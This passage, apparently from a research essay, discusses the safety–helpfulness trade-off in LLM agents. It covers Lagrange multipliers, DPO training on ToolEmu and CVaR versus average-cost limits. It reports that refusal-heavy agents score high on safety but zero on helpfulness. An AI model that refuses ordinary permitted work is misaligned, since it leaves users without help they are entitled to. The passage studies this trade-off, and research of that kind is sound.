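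Some improvements in safety may require very little sacrifice. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) had agents complete ordinary tasks before receiving a harmful request. After 20 such tasks, Qwen3-4B acted safely in 72.5% of cases, compared with 44.1% when the harmful request came first. They report that this preparation preserved performance on ordinary tool tasks, although it takes extra computation.

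### The trade-off curve

Suppose a developer trains the best possible agent at each threshold $d$ and plots its average reward, $V(d)$. The curve can't fall as $d$ rises, because a looser limit still allows every policy that met the stricter one. Where the curve is smooth, its slope is the Lagrange multiplier:

$$V'(d) = \lambda$$

On the disk-space task, the slope is 2, which is the multiplier at which deleting immediately and backing up score the same. If completing a task earns a reward of 1, preventing one data loss means giving up the reward from two completed tasks. Most users would gladly accept that trade, but they might not if it meant giving up the reward from 100,000 tasks. If a developer published $\lambda$ as well as $d$, outsiders could make the comparison that ALARP requires, although multipliers can oscillate and reward is only a rough measure of usefulness.

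Plaut measured this trade-off on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks that includes a request to free space on a nearly full disk. He used DPO to train four open models for safety, for helpfulness, for one and then the other, or for both at once. The safer versions tended to be less helpful, and a straight line explained 77% of the variation. Training on the average of the two scores only produced another point on that line. The average works like a fixed penalty with equal weights, so a threshold might just have selected a different point.

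The order of training affected which gains lasted. An average of 84% of the safety gains remained after later helpfulness training, but almost none of the helpfulness gains remained after later safety training.

Better combinations of safety and helpfulness are possible. A complete refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, but an agent that gathers information and then acts safely can score 3 on both. With one of the two evaluators, GPT-5.1 scored 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness, whereas Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.39 and 2.25 before Plaut's training. The line therefore reflects the limits of these models and this training method rather than a fixed law. Plaut also had much less data for training on both goals together, which may explain why the version trained that way did no better.

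Supporters of tail objectives can argue that these objectives make caution less burdensome by leaving ordinary runs alone. Suppose an agent leaves clutter (a cost of 1) in 99% of runs and destroys data (a cost of 100) in the other 1%, for an average cost of 1.99. It could meet an average limit of 1 by cleaning up the clutter on every ordinary run and still destroy data just as often. At $\alpha = 0.05$, that cleanup would lower its CVaR only from 20.8 to 20. To meet a CVaR limit of 5, it would have to reduce the data loss, and if it prevented the loss entirely, it could leave the clutter.

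This advantage disappears when ordinary runs have no cost, because CVaR is then a multiple of the average cost. The agent also can't know in advance which runs will end up in the tail. If a folder with the only copy of something looks like any other folder, the agent has to make a backup every time, and the tail objective burdens ordinary runs as much as an objective based on average cost would.

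For tool-using agents, the data don't yet support the argument. None of the measurements of refusals and task success above compares a tail objective with an average one. In the control tasks that Tangri and Calliess used, CPO earned less reward with a CVaR limit than with a limit on the violation rate, but the CVaR limit was also stricter. A fair test would be to train the same agent with each objective, adjust the thresholds until both versions caused severe failures equally often, and then compare how many harmless tasks each completed.
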